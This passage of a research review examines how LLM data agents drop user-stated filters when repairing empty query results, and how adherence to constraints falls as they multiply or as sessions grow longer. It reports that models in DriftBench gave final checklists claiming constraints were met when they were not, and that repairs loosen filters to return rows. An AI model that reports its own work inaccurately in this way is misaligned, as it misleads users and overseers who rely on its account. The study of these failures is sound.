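Wang and colleagues observed that models tend to remove blank values by adding a condition such as IS NOT NULL, which usually goes against the user's intent. Their instruction for blank values tells the model to reconsider its approach, since a blank may mean it chose the wrong column, and to add no such filter unless the question asks for one. The instruction does not prevent the model from dropping a filter that the question does ask for. The failed invoice total would probably fall under this instruction too, since the sum comes back blank, and the model would then not receive the advice about label formats.

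The warning can also be wrong. MCI-SQL failed a question about which country the oldest driver is from. Its query lacked the reference query's filter excluding drivers with no recorded birth date. SQLite puts blanks first when it sorts dates from earliest to latest, so without that filter the "oldest" driver can be one whose age is unknown.

MCI-SQL passes some conditions on to its later steps as rules. It protects "critical filters whose removal leads to empty outputs" and marks other conditions as unnecessary. This test seems unlikely to protect the quarter filter, because removing one of several conditions joined by AND can only add rows, so it can't empty the result. The test also doesn't check whether the user stated the condition.

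On BIRD's development set, the correction step raised accuracy from 69.36% to 71.05% for a single query, and from 71.12% to 72.87% when the system chose among nine queries by vote. These gains come from all four instructions together, so they don't show how much the handling of empty results contributed.

### Chain-of-Query

*CHAIN-OF-QUERY* (Sui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model build a query one clause at a time. The model first selects the relevant columns without any filter. A planner, which is another call to the model, then decides whether the question needs a WHERE clause. If so, the model writes one and the harness runs the query. If the query returns an error, a further call tries to correct the clause. If the correction fails, the agent goes back to the last query that ran. Once the planner judges the data sufficient, the model reads the result and answers in words.

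Under the correction prompt, the model should retrieve rows that help to interpret the question, "even if loosely filtered". It may remove conditions "when value mismatches are likely", but the prompt also includes this instruction: "Do not remove constraints that clearly align with the question." In the invoice example, both instructions apply to the quarter condition, because the quarter is clearly part of the question but its value doesn't match the table. The prompt has no rule for which instruction takes priority, though it ends with a reminder that a runnable query is better than an overly strict one that returns nothing.

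The fallback offers no protection, because the last query that ran may predate the WHERE clause and have no filter on quarter, amount or customer. If the agent then adds up the amounts, it gets $100,900.

Chain-of-Query's last step is a partial safeguard, because the model receives the question again along with the retrieved rows. With seven invoices, it could still use the quarter labels to leave out E. That works for small tables like the Wikipedia tables in most of the paper's tests, but not for a ledger with thousands of rows or a total the database has already computed. The prompt for this step also tells the model to assume it can always find an answer, which discourages a reply of "none".

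With GPT-3.5, Chain-of-Query correctly answered 74.77% of the questions in WikiTQ, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables, while the best earlier system answered 61.11%. With GPT-4.1 it reached 84.92%, against 75.78% for the next best method tested. Sui and colleagues also report that only 3.34% of its queries were invalid with GPT-3.5, compared with 9.48% for the best earlier SQL system. They count a query as invalid if it fails to run, so a repair that gets a query to run by deleting a filter improves this figure even if the answer is wrong. They did not test the system without the correction prompt, so the prompt's effect on accuracy is unknown.

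### Retrying, diagnosing and substituting

Other systems have simpler rules. According to Wang and colleagues, the earlier RSL-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL regenerate the query until they get a non-empty result or reach a retry limit. *THOR* (2025) also regenerates the query after an empty result, up to a fixed number of times. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) has the model check the output for missing filters, but the model receives only the question and a summary of the result with some sample rows, not the query. It might spot a Q2 invoice in a list, but if the result is a total, it would see only one plausible number.

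In *SDE-SQL* (Xie, Dai and Jiang, 2025), the system finds the cause of the failure before it changes the query. A program splits the failed query into smaller queries with fewer conditions and runs them separately. In the invoice example, "over 10,000" alone matches five rows and "external" matches six, but "Q3 2026" matches none, so the quarter label is the problem. The model then runs trial queries to find a fix, and its prompt for the final revision includes an instruction not to omit necessary conditions.

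The trial queries used for diagnosis seem to account for most of the benefit of repair. With Qwen2.5-72B, the full system scored 67.67% on BIRD. Without the trial queries it scored 65.97%, only about half a point above the 65.45% it scored with no repair step.

Still, Xie and colleagues list five causes of an empty result, all of them mistakes in the query. If each condition matches some rows but the combination matches none, they suspect that the model chose the wrong column for one condition or expressed the same condition twice. A request for "intercompany invoices from Q2" fits this pattern because the table contains one intercompany invoice (D) and one Q2 invoice (E), but no invoice that is both. The right answer is "none", so changing the query to return rows would make the answer wrong.

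SafeQL changes only the faulty part of a query. For an empty result, it can replace a column or a value, and Lee and Kim also mention relaxing a comparison. It then searches for the repaired query closest to the original, with the distance between two queries defined as

δ = α · d_struct + (1 − α) · d_embed

The first term measures how much the structure of the query changed. The second measures how much the new words differ in meaning from the words they replaced, based on a language model's numerical representations. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two.

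This method keeps the other conditions intact and suits errors such as "leo" for "Leo". But substitution can alter a limit without removing it. Suppose the user asks for external invoices over $50,000 and there are none. If repair of empty results is switched on, the search must continue. It could replace 50,000 with a value from the table, such as 18,200, and return invoice G. The distance measures closeness to the model's first query, not to the user's request. Lee and Kim let operators configure repair separately for each type of error, so an operator could turn it off for empty results.

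### The case for repair

Switching off all such repairs would lose many correct answers, because empty results often come from mismatched values. *Iteration Without Elaboration* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash writing one query without looking at the data with the same model running queries and revising them in a loop. On EHR-SQL, a set of questions about hospital records, the loop raised accuracy from 45.9% to 72.2%. The hospital database has conventions that a model is unlikely to guess, such as lower-case drug names and dates shifted to around the year 2100. On a corrected subset of BIRD, whose databases are more familiar, accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 79.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

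The changes on individual questions show that the loop also has a cost.

| Benchmark | Questions | Wrong in one attempt, right with the loop | Right in one attempt, wrong with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHR-SQL | 934 | 283 | 38 |
| BIRD, corrected subset | 498 | 56 | 53 |

On BIRD, the loop lost almost as many correct answers as it gained. Lu and colleagues don't report why those answers changed. Repair after a failure may have removed a filter, but the changes could also come from variation in the model's answers between runs or from the loop's exploration before the first full query.

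Their full system, which has the model build queries from a fixed set of operations, also has the most careful instructions for empty results. When a query returns no rows, the model must first check that its filter values exist in the data. The prompt lists common causes of a false zero, such as the wrong date format, capitalisation or kind of join. The model may report that there is no answer only after confirming that the filters are correct and the result is "genuinely empty". These instructions recognise that an empty result can come from a mistake in the query or from a lack of matching data, but Lu and colleagues did not separately test how well the model follows them.

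### When the right answer is an empty set

To measure whether repair wrongly loosens or removes filters, a benchmark would need questions with no matching rows and a separate score for them. Spider comes closest, since Xie and colleagues found that many of its queries return empty results. They give this as the reason their system gained little on Spider. If an agent loosens a filter on one of these questions and returns rows, it loses the point because the reference query returns none. But Spider's overall score doesn't separate these losses from other errors.

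A wrong query can also easily match an empty answer by coincidence. For example, a query with a misspelt quarter label returns an empty list. A useful test would therefore pair each question that has an empty answer with a second version of the data in which some rows match.

Lu and colleagues left EHR-SQL's unanswerable questions out of their tests. Including them would not have filled the gap, because an unanswerable question differs from one whose answer is "none". For example, the question of which invoices a customer disputed is unanswerable because the invoice table has no column for disputes, while the question of which external invoices exceed $50,000 can be answered from the table, and the answer is "none".

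The prompts and algorithms of Wang, Sui, Xie, Lu and their colleagues show how a repair can remove or loosen a condition that the user stated. These researchers all report overall accuracy, but none of them counts how often this happens.

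## How adherence changes when a request contains many requirements

An agent can meet each requirement in a request reliably and still often miss at least one of them. Suppose a user asks for Q3 invoices over $10,000, excluding intercompany items and credit notes, converted to dollars, with one row per customer, only the five largest customers, sorted from largest to smallest, rounded to whole dollars and placed on a new sheet. That makes ten requirements. If the agent meets each one 97% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that it meets all ten is

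0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

About one result in four would then break at least one requirement. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Rate for each requirement | All of 3 met | All of 5 met | All of 10 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

To get all ten right in 95% of its attempts, the agent would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time.

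Independence means that missing one requirement makes the agent neither more nor less likely to miss another. The agent would meet all ten requirements in 97% of its attempts if failures always occurred together, but in only 70% if no attempt had more than one failure. The figure for independent failures is close to the bottom of that range, so the share of fully correct results is higher if failures tend to cluster.

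### Up to twelve constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tests 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types. The prompts ask for short texts, such as an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Code checks every constraint, and the program that generates the prompts rejects combinations that no text could satisfy.

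The average rate at which models met a single constraint fell slowly as the number of constraints k rose. It closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added constraint lowered the rate to about 92% of its previous value. At eight constraints, the models met 41% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of the prompts.

Vasileva calls the gap that opens between these two rates a "phase transition", a physics term for an abrupt change, but neither rate changes abruptly at any number of constraints. On the fitted curve, the share of prompts with every constraint met falls by nearly a third with each added constraint, starting from the second.

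The models differ widely. The last column below gives the smallest number of constraints at which each model met all of them in fewer than half of the prompts.

| Model | Constraints met, 1 at a time | 4 at a time | 8 at a time | 12 at a time | All met in under half from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
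| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

For 12 of the 15 models, that number was three or lower. Performance with one constraint poorly predicted performance with more. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second with one constraint but fell behind Llama 3.1 405B with eight.

Some of the decline comes from the test conditions. Refusals account for about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on solvable prompts. Other models used up their output limit on reasoning before they finished the answer. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words), the model moved from tenth place to second. The tests did not include the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 models that Xu and colleagues used for their cutoff requests.

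### Whether real failures are independent

To see whether constraints interfere with each other, Vasileva computed a correlation for 601 pairs, comparing only prompts with the same number of constraints. The measure is 0 if two constraints fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average was 0.067, and only one pair had a negative value. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences can fail both a sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. Similarly, an agent that uses the payment date when the user meant the invoice date may get both "Q3" and "more than 30 days old" wrong.

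The paper concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every constraint is roughly the product of the separate rates. Its figures suggest this estimate is too low. On prompts with six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of the individual constraints. Raising that rate to the sixth power gives 40%, but the model met all six in at least half of the prompts. Even weak correlations between failures add up, because six constraints form 15 pairs.

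The clustering is much stronger in some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of all constraints and satisfied every constraint in 39.4% of the prompts, so most of its answers were either entirely right or badly wrong. Refusals and cut-off answers have this effect because they can fail every constraint at once. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of all constraints but satisfied every constraint in only 12.4% of the prompts, so it often met some and missed others. In a data analysis, these partial failures are harder to notice because the user receives a normal-looking result with one filter missing.

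### Constraints inside other constraints

Requirements can also depend on each other by design. A user may ask for a workbook with three sheets, one of which lists the Q3 invoices and has a total in its last row. If the agent never creates that sheet, it can't meet any of the requirements for its contents.

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tests this kind of nesting with 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths. At depth 0, the constraints apply to the response as a whole. At depth 3, they apply to parts of the response three levels down, such as an entry in a list inside a field inside a larger structure. In one example, the model must write a news brief as a JSON object, which is text organized into named fields. The headline must include two given words and be at most 60 characters long, and another field must list three items of at most 15 words each. A program locates each part and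 then checks it. If it can't find a part, everything inside that part fails too.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

The table shows the share of prompts in which the model met every constraint. The other four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, reached at most 4% at depth 3. Scores for all seven models fell most between depth 0 and depth 1.

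Deeper prompts also tend to have more constraints, so nesting is not the only reason for the decline. The paper's example for depth 0 has one constraint, and its example for depth 3 has six. The scores also depend on a rule that counts everything inside a missing part as failed. At depth 3, GPT-5.5 met 66.9% of the individual constraints. If it met each of six constraints independently at that rate, it would meet all six 9% of the time, but the actual rate was 35.3%. Nested failures come in groups, so multiplying the individual rates does not give the rate of meeting all of them.

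Mao and Chen also ranked the constraint types by how often the seven models together met them. Four of the five hardest types are numeric:

| Constraint | All models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of characters | 53.5% | 90.1% | 68.2% | 28.5% |
| number of words | 67.3% | 96.7% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| first word of a given paragraph | 73.2% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 58.2% |
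| value from a fixed list | 75.6% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| number of sentences | 81.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% | 62.0% |

The third type counts as numeric because the model has to find, for example, the fourth paragraph. Weaker models account for most of the difficulty with numbers. GPT-5.5 met the four numeric types in 90 to 98% of cases and did worst on the remaining type, choosing a value from a fixed list. These rates seem to leave out constraints whose surrounding part was missing from the response, since GPT-5.5 met only 65.3% of all constraints in the benchmark. Its failures probably came mostly from the structure of the response, and much less from counting.

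### The same instruction in other words

A user who asks for invoices "over $10,000" one day may write "above 10k" the next and expect the same result. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still follow an instruction after small changes like this. They started with IFEval, a widely used set of 541 prompts with constraints that code can check, and expanded each prompt into ten versions: the original, three rewordings, three with an extra requirement, and three with a slightly different number or task. A model succeeds on a prompt only if it follows all ten versions.

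GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but followed all ten versions of a prompt in only 78.4% of cases, the best result among 46 models. Rewording alone caused the smallest part of the drop. GPT-5 followed the original and its three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% for the original and the three versions with a changed number or task.

Adherence fell to 86.5% when the request included an extra requirement, which Dong and colleagues did not score. The extra requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, was compatible with the others, so the drop means that adding a requirement can make a model miss one it would otherwise have met.

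A pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, varied only the word limit, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words could make the model fail on many prompts, even though the new limit is looser.

Failures also cluster across versions of a prompt. GPT-5 followed all ten versions in 78.4% of cases, but would have done so in only 66% if each version were as easy as the original and failures were independent. Some cases are hard for the model however the user phrases them. Vasileva found the same with identical prompts. Given five attempts at each prompt, three models improved only about two-fifths as much as they would have if the attempts were independent, because they tended to repeat the same failure. Two runs with the same total are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, because both may lack the same filter.

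### When reasoning helps and when it distracts

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning step by step before answering often made models worse at following long lists of requirements. When models were told to reason this way, 13 of 14 scored lower on IFEval. All the scores fell on ComplexBench, whose prompts combine constraints that depend on each other. The size of the loss varied. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

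The researchers read more than 1,500 cases to see what had changed. Reasoning helped models produce valid formats and meet exact requirements for words and letters, such as using the letter "q" six times. But when a prompt had several constraints, the models often used their reasoning to plan the content and then missed a simple mechanical limit, such as a word count. They also added explanations or translations that were meant to be useful but broke a constraint.

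Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. After reasoning, the models usually gave less weight to the words that state the constraints. In a small Qwen model, the decrease was larger on average when reasoning had hurt the answer. This is weak evidence of a cause because the weights always add up to one, so any long passage between the prompt and the answer leaves less for each word of the prompt, whether or not the model is still using the constraints.

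IFHierBench seems to support the view that reasoning helps models follow constraints. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that kept a substantial score at depth 3, both ran with a high reasoning setting. Claude began almost every reasoning text with a numbered list of the prompt's constraints, while GPT-5.5 worked out how to satisfy individual constraints. Mao and Chen conclude that these models succeed because they reason about the constraints before they respond.

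However, they did not run either model with reasoning switched off, and elsewhere in the paper they credit the models' size and training data. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers, but satisfied only 2.7% of the prompts at depth 3. Dong and colleagues made a better comparison by varying the amount of reasoning within the same model. More reasoning usually made the four models they tested more reliable, especially GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

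Vasileva asked three models to plan before writing and compared them with the same models given an equal output allowance but no instruction to plan. Planning made no consistent difference. The larger allowance did help DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose success rate first dropped below half at five constraints instead of three. Researchers who give a reasoning model a larger output allowance can therefore mistake the effect of the allowance for an effect of reasoning.

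The findings are compatible if what a model reasons about matters more than how long it reasons. Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and the result. Their models were also older and mostly small, and many had no training in this kind of reasoning. Perhaps newer models go through the constraints one by one while older ones planned the content, but none of the four studies tests this directly.

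### How much of this applies to filters

These studies mostly concern limits on the model's own text, and none has a model write a database query or edit a workbook. A model asked for exactly 50 words has to keep count as it writes, usually without a tool, but it can apply a filter by writing `amount > 10000` once, and the database then tests every row. The failure rates above therefore do not transfer to filters. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, newer models rarely got a single, clearly worded condition wrong.

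The results for individual constraint types show the same pattern. In Vasileva's tests, adherence to constraints on text structure fell about twice as fast as adherence to constraints on particular words.

| Constraint | Met when it was the only one | Met across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| include certain words | 98% | 80% |
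| avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

Of these instructions, including certain words is probably the most similar to adding a condition to a query. The model can do it at one point in the text without keeping count. Models included required words much more reliably than they kept to a paragraph count, but they still left the words out more often when the prompt contained other constraints. Refusals and cut-off answers may explain part of that increase.

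The risk of omission may carry over to data analysis. A database can apply a filter correctly to millions of rows, but only if the model includes that filter in the query. A user can check an essay's length by counting the words, but can't tell from a total which filters were applied. In the ten-part invoice request, a user would see at once that the rows are unsorted or that the new sheet is missing, but could easily overlook a single credit note included in the sum. These studies also put every requirement in one prompt, so they don't measure what an agent loses when the requirements are spread over a long session.

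## How limits lose their effect over long tasks

Users often state a limit once and expect it to hold for the rest of a session. Suppose the first request says "leave intercompany items out of everything we do today", and twenty requests later the user asks for the total of Q3 invoices over $10,000. The right answer is still $53,600. If the agent returns $66,100, it has included invoice D, but the total doesn't show why the agent stopped applying the exclusion.

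### Three explanations and a test

The model may no longer have access to the limit. A long session can fill the context window, and the harness may then delete or summarise the oldest messages. If the summary leaves out the intercompany rule, the model has no record of it. Even if the rule is still in the context window, the model may fail to find it among everything that came later.

Another possibility is recall without compliance: the model can restate the limit correctly, but its work breaks it.

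A later request may also conflict with the limit. If the user says the total looks low and asks the agent to capture all the revenue, the agent may add the intercompany invoices back to satisfy the newest message. Such a conflict can lead a model to break a rule it remembers, so both explanations can apply to the same mistake.

To help tell the explanations apart, researchers can ask the model to restate the limit, which shows whether it still has access to it. They can also run an equally long session in which the later requests are neutral. If the model follows the limit in that session but not in the original one, the content of the requests matters more than their number.

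Asking the model to state the rule mid-session would spoil the test, because its answer would repeat the rule in the conversation. Researchers therefore use a forked test, in which they copy the conversation, ask for the rule in one copy, and ask for the next piece of work in the other.

| | Work keeps the limit | Work breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model restates the limit | limit in force | recall without compliance |
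| Model does not restate it | limit kept without recall | probably lost access |

Asking the model to restate a limit prompts it to look for that limit, which a request for a total does not do. A correct restatement therefore shows that the limit was available, but the model may still have given it little weight while writing the query.

### DriftBench

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) uses a forked test in a benchmark called DriftBench. Models write a study proposal from a research brief under four conditions. The 38 briefs come from 24 fields, and each has an objective, five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget cap or a minimum sample size, and three to five "banned moves".

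| Condition | User turns | Requests after the brief |
|---|---|---|
| single request | 1 | none |
| neutral | 6 | "Continue" four times, then the final proposal |
| pressure | 6 | make it more novel, strengthen it, add a component, tighten it, then the final proposal |
| pressure with checkpoints | 6, plus 2 reviews | as under pressure, with a structured review of the brief after turns 2 and 4 |

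Seven models worked on every brief twice under each condition. Twelve of the 2,128 planned runs failed, which left 2,116. Under the standing instructions, the model had to track the hard constraints and refuse any refinement that would violate one, so it did not have to decide which request took priority.

A model judge scored each final proposal from 0 to 4 on how well it kept to the constraints. A 4 means the proposal fully respects every constraint, a 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and a 2 or lower means it clearly violates at least one. After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the objective, the constraints and the banned moves in a forked copy of the conversation. Kruthof counts a run as recall without compliance if the last restatement reproduced at least 80% of the constraints and banned moves but the final proposal scored below 4.

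Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each scored all seven models under pressure.

| Model | Recall without compliance, Opus 4.6 as judge | Recall without compliance, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not met per run, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
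| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The last column gives the average share of a brief's hard constraints that the proposal stretched or violated. It is much lower than the other two because they count a whole run if even one constraint was stretched. Sonnet stretched or violated at least one constraint in three-quarters of its runs but kept about 94% of the individual constraints.

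Recall was almost perfect, and every restatement that the model finished passed the 80% threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to do worse at first only because an output limit had cut its answers short. With more room, it reproduced everything. The longest conversation filled 6.3% of the model's context window. Lost access therefore explains almost none of these failures. Kruthof kept the conversations short to rule out that explanation, so the result doesn't show how often an agent loses a limit in a session that lasts for hours or that a harness has summarised.

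### How much the conversation contributed

Models also missed constraints when they wrote the proposal in one go, so the rates in the table don't measure how much the models lost along the way. With Opus as judge, the average score fell from 3.77 for the single request to 3.45 under the pressure condition. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the scores were lower but the drop was almost the same, from 3.24 to 2.90. As a subject, GPT-5.4 had practically the same average under both conditions whichever judge scored it, so the pressure doesn't seem to explain its rates of 7.9% and 42.1%.

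The neutral condition separates the effect of the number of turns from the effect of their content. Only one set of scores covers all four conditions. In that set, GPT-5.4 scores Sonnet, and Opus scores the other models.

| Condition | Runs that scored below 4 |
|---|---|
| single request | 33.2% |
| neutral | 31.3% |
| pressure | 53.2% |
| pressure with checkpoints | 46.6% |

Six turns of conversation raised the failure rate when they included requests for a bolder study, but not by themselves. This is the best evidence in DriftBench that later requests make models less likely to follow earlier limits. Kruthof accepts that part of the effect may be adaptation to the latest turn. But he argues that if models were simply following the latest message, they should all have done so equally, and identical prompts produced very different results. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because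 models can differ in how readily they follow the latest message.

Constraints also lost their effect early. Opus scored every turn for two of the models, Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4. Under pressure, 42.1% of Flash-Lite's first proposals fell short of a constraint. The second turn was the first to ask for something more novel, and after it the share rose to 78.9%. By the fifth turn it was 86.8%. For GPT-5.4 it never went above 21.1%. A single follow-up request can therefore cause most of the increase, so keeping a conversation to two turns doesn't necessarily prevent the problem.

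Under pressure, the five commercial models missed 25.7% of the caps on money and other resources and 15.7% of the limits on count or scope, but only 6.0% of the minimum sample sizes and 3.0% of the time windows. This pattern is consistent with the idea that models exceed limits by adding components, since each addition costs money and makes the study larger but need not change the time window. The evidence is thin because the briefs contain only seven resource caps and seven count limits in total, and a language model sorted the constraints into types. The increase in misses from a single request to pressure also did not differ detectably between types.

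### Stretched constraints and human raters

Opus, acting as judge, rated most of the failures as mild. Among runs where the agent recalled the constraint but didn't comply with it, Opus gave 91.1% a score of 3, meaning that the agent stretched the constraint. This split depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 as judge, about a third of such runs scored below 3. With a more sceptical judge prompt, tried on five of the models, 87.0% of such runs scored below 3.

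Human raters were stricter than the ordinary judge. Four volunteers, including Kruthof, rated 110 proposals, with three ratings for each. The raters and a model judge both checked the same 486 constraints one by one. The raters' median verdict was "violated" for 27 of them, while the judge marked none as violated. If stretched constraints count too, the raters found 61 problems and the judge found 26. The judge's overall scores identified only 5 of the 30 proposals in which the raters found a clear violation.

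The judge and the raters may differ partly because only the judge saw the checklist at the end of the proposals, where the models claimed to have met the constraints. The raters also disagreed among themselves. Over a set of 55 proposals, the most lenient marked 15 violations and the strictest marked 86. Like the judges, though, the raters found violations more often under pressure, in 15 of 41 proposals compared with 2 of 26 from a single request.

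The five commercial models departed from a constraint 282 times in the two pressure conditions, and none of their final checklists flagged a departure. The checklist mentioned the constraint in 229 of those cases and marked it as met in 223 of the 229. An agent's closing statement that it applied all the filters deserves the same suspicion as these checklists.

The models in DriftBench wrote research proposals and had no data to query. A proposal can stretch a budget by being vague about costs, but a query must use an exact threshold, such as amounts over 10,000. The 93.4% for Llama therefore doesn't estimate how often an agent drops a filter. DriftBench is better evidence that a model can recall a limit and still break it than of how often this happens.

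### A threshold that was ten times too low

One of the briefs, for a study of measles outbreaks in US counties, includes the row filter "no counties with fewer than 10000 residents". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's first proposal kept all counties with at least 1,000 residents. The model repeated the wrong number in every later checklist, each time noting that the constraint was satisfied. When it was asked for the constraints in a forked copy of the conversation after the fifth turn, it gave the right number, 10,000.

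Pressure for more novelty can't have caused this error, because the error was already in the first proposal, before any such request. The user's brief set the threshold at 10,000, but the model wrote 1,000 and kept using its own figure. Its restatements after turns 2 and 4 also gave the limit as 1,000 residents. Those restatements would still have passed the 80% cut because the other eight items were right.

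A data agent could make the same mistake by copying the condition from one query to the next. If the first query has a threshold of 1,000 instead of 10,000, the tenth will too, and the tables will all agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Reuse can also help. If the agent saves a table of external invoices and keeps working from it, the exclusion still applies even if the model never refers to it again. A research proposal has no comparable safeguard, because the model writes each version from scratch.

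The case also shows that an overall score can be lenient. The judge that gave the published scores labeled the population limit "ambiguously handled" and gave the run a 3. A judge that checked each constraint separately marked the limit as violated because the threshold was too low by a factor of ten.

### Reminders and checkpoints

Having models review the brief at checkpoints had mixed results in DriftBench, so losing track of constraints may not fully explain why models break them.

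| Model | Recall without compliance, pressure | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (GPT-5.4 as judge) | 98.7% | 86.8% |

Qwen improved most on these figures, while Llama and Flash-Lite hardly changed. Sonnet's results are hard to interpret because an output limit cut off many of its final proposals. Among the complete ones, the rate fell from 26 of 26 to 11 of 20, a bigger improvement than Qwen's but based on few runs.

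Kruthof also had a second model check every constraint after each turn and, when it saw a clear violation, name the constraint in a warning. He tried this with the four models that had the highest rates. Only Flash-Lite's rate fell detectably, from 76.3% to 50.0%. The warnings depended on the second model's reading of the proposal, and it may have missed violations or flagged false ones.

### StateTrack-Bench

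In DriftBench, the user's later requests openly call for a more ambitious study. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) uses ordinary follow-up questions instead. In its benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, the user sets one lasting rule and then asks related questions without repeating it. A later request, at turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, tests whether the model still applies the rule. The five categories of rules are numbers, format, persona, remembered facts and logical rules.

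A model's score is what they call strict joint retention:

R = (1 / (|C| · |T|)) · Σ J(c, t)

C is the set of five categories and T is the set of five turns, so the sum runs over 25 combinations. J is 1 if the output follows the lasting rule and answers the current request, and 0 otherwise. Each model gets 125 probes, 25 per category, which is only five for each combination of category and turn.

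The forked test yields two more values for each probe: r is 1 if the model restates the rule correctly, and b is 1 if its work follows the rule. The share of recall without compliance is then

SIC⁺ = (number of probes with r = 1 and b = 0) / (number of probes)

The abbreviation stands for "State Integrity Collapse", Zhu and Yuan's name for the phenomenon. They compare whether the model recalls a rule (r) with whether it follows the rule (b) on each probe, because averages could hide the phenomenon. For example, if a model recalls one rule but breaks it, and follows another but can't restate it, its averages for r and b are the same even though the two differ on both rules.

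They asked for the rule after each of the 79 failures.

| Model | Strict joint retention | Failures (of 125) | Rule recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 47 | 43 |

The models recalled the rule in 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 47 of the failures, but without it, the models still recalled the rule in 27 of 32 (84.4%). Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the third-lowest failure rate in DriftBench with either judge, so a good result on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

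The 88.6% figure probably overstates how often models recall a rule but break it. A probe counts as a failure even if the model kept the rule but answered the current request badly, so the 70 can include such cases as rules recalled but broken. In a smaller check with 70 outputs, Zhu and Yuan scored compliance with the rule separately from the answer to the request. Thirty outputs failed the joint criterion, but only 13 broke the rule, and the model had restated the rule correctly in just 3 of those 13. In another 10 outputs, the model followed a rule that it did not restate, and in at least one of these it refused to state the rule.

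Unlike in the main result, most of the broken rules in the small check went together with failed recall. The check covers only ten outputs per model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for almost all the failed restatements. Gemini restated none of its ten rules in this check, after recalling 43 of 47 in the main test. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the way of asking matters a great deal. The request is to list all active instructions, and a model may decline for reasons unrelated to memory. When a model follows a rule it won't restate, restatement is clearly a poor measure of whether it has access to the rule.

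A smaller problem is that GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the seven models, although the paper states that it never evaluated itself. Two other models regraded 200 outputs and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94.0% and 91.5% of them, so this overlap is unlikely to have changed the results much.

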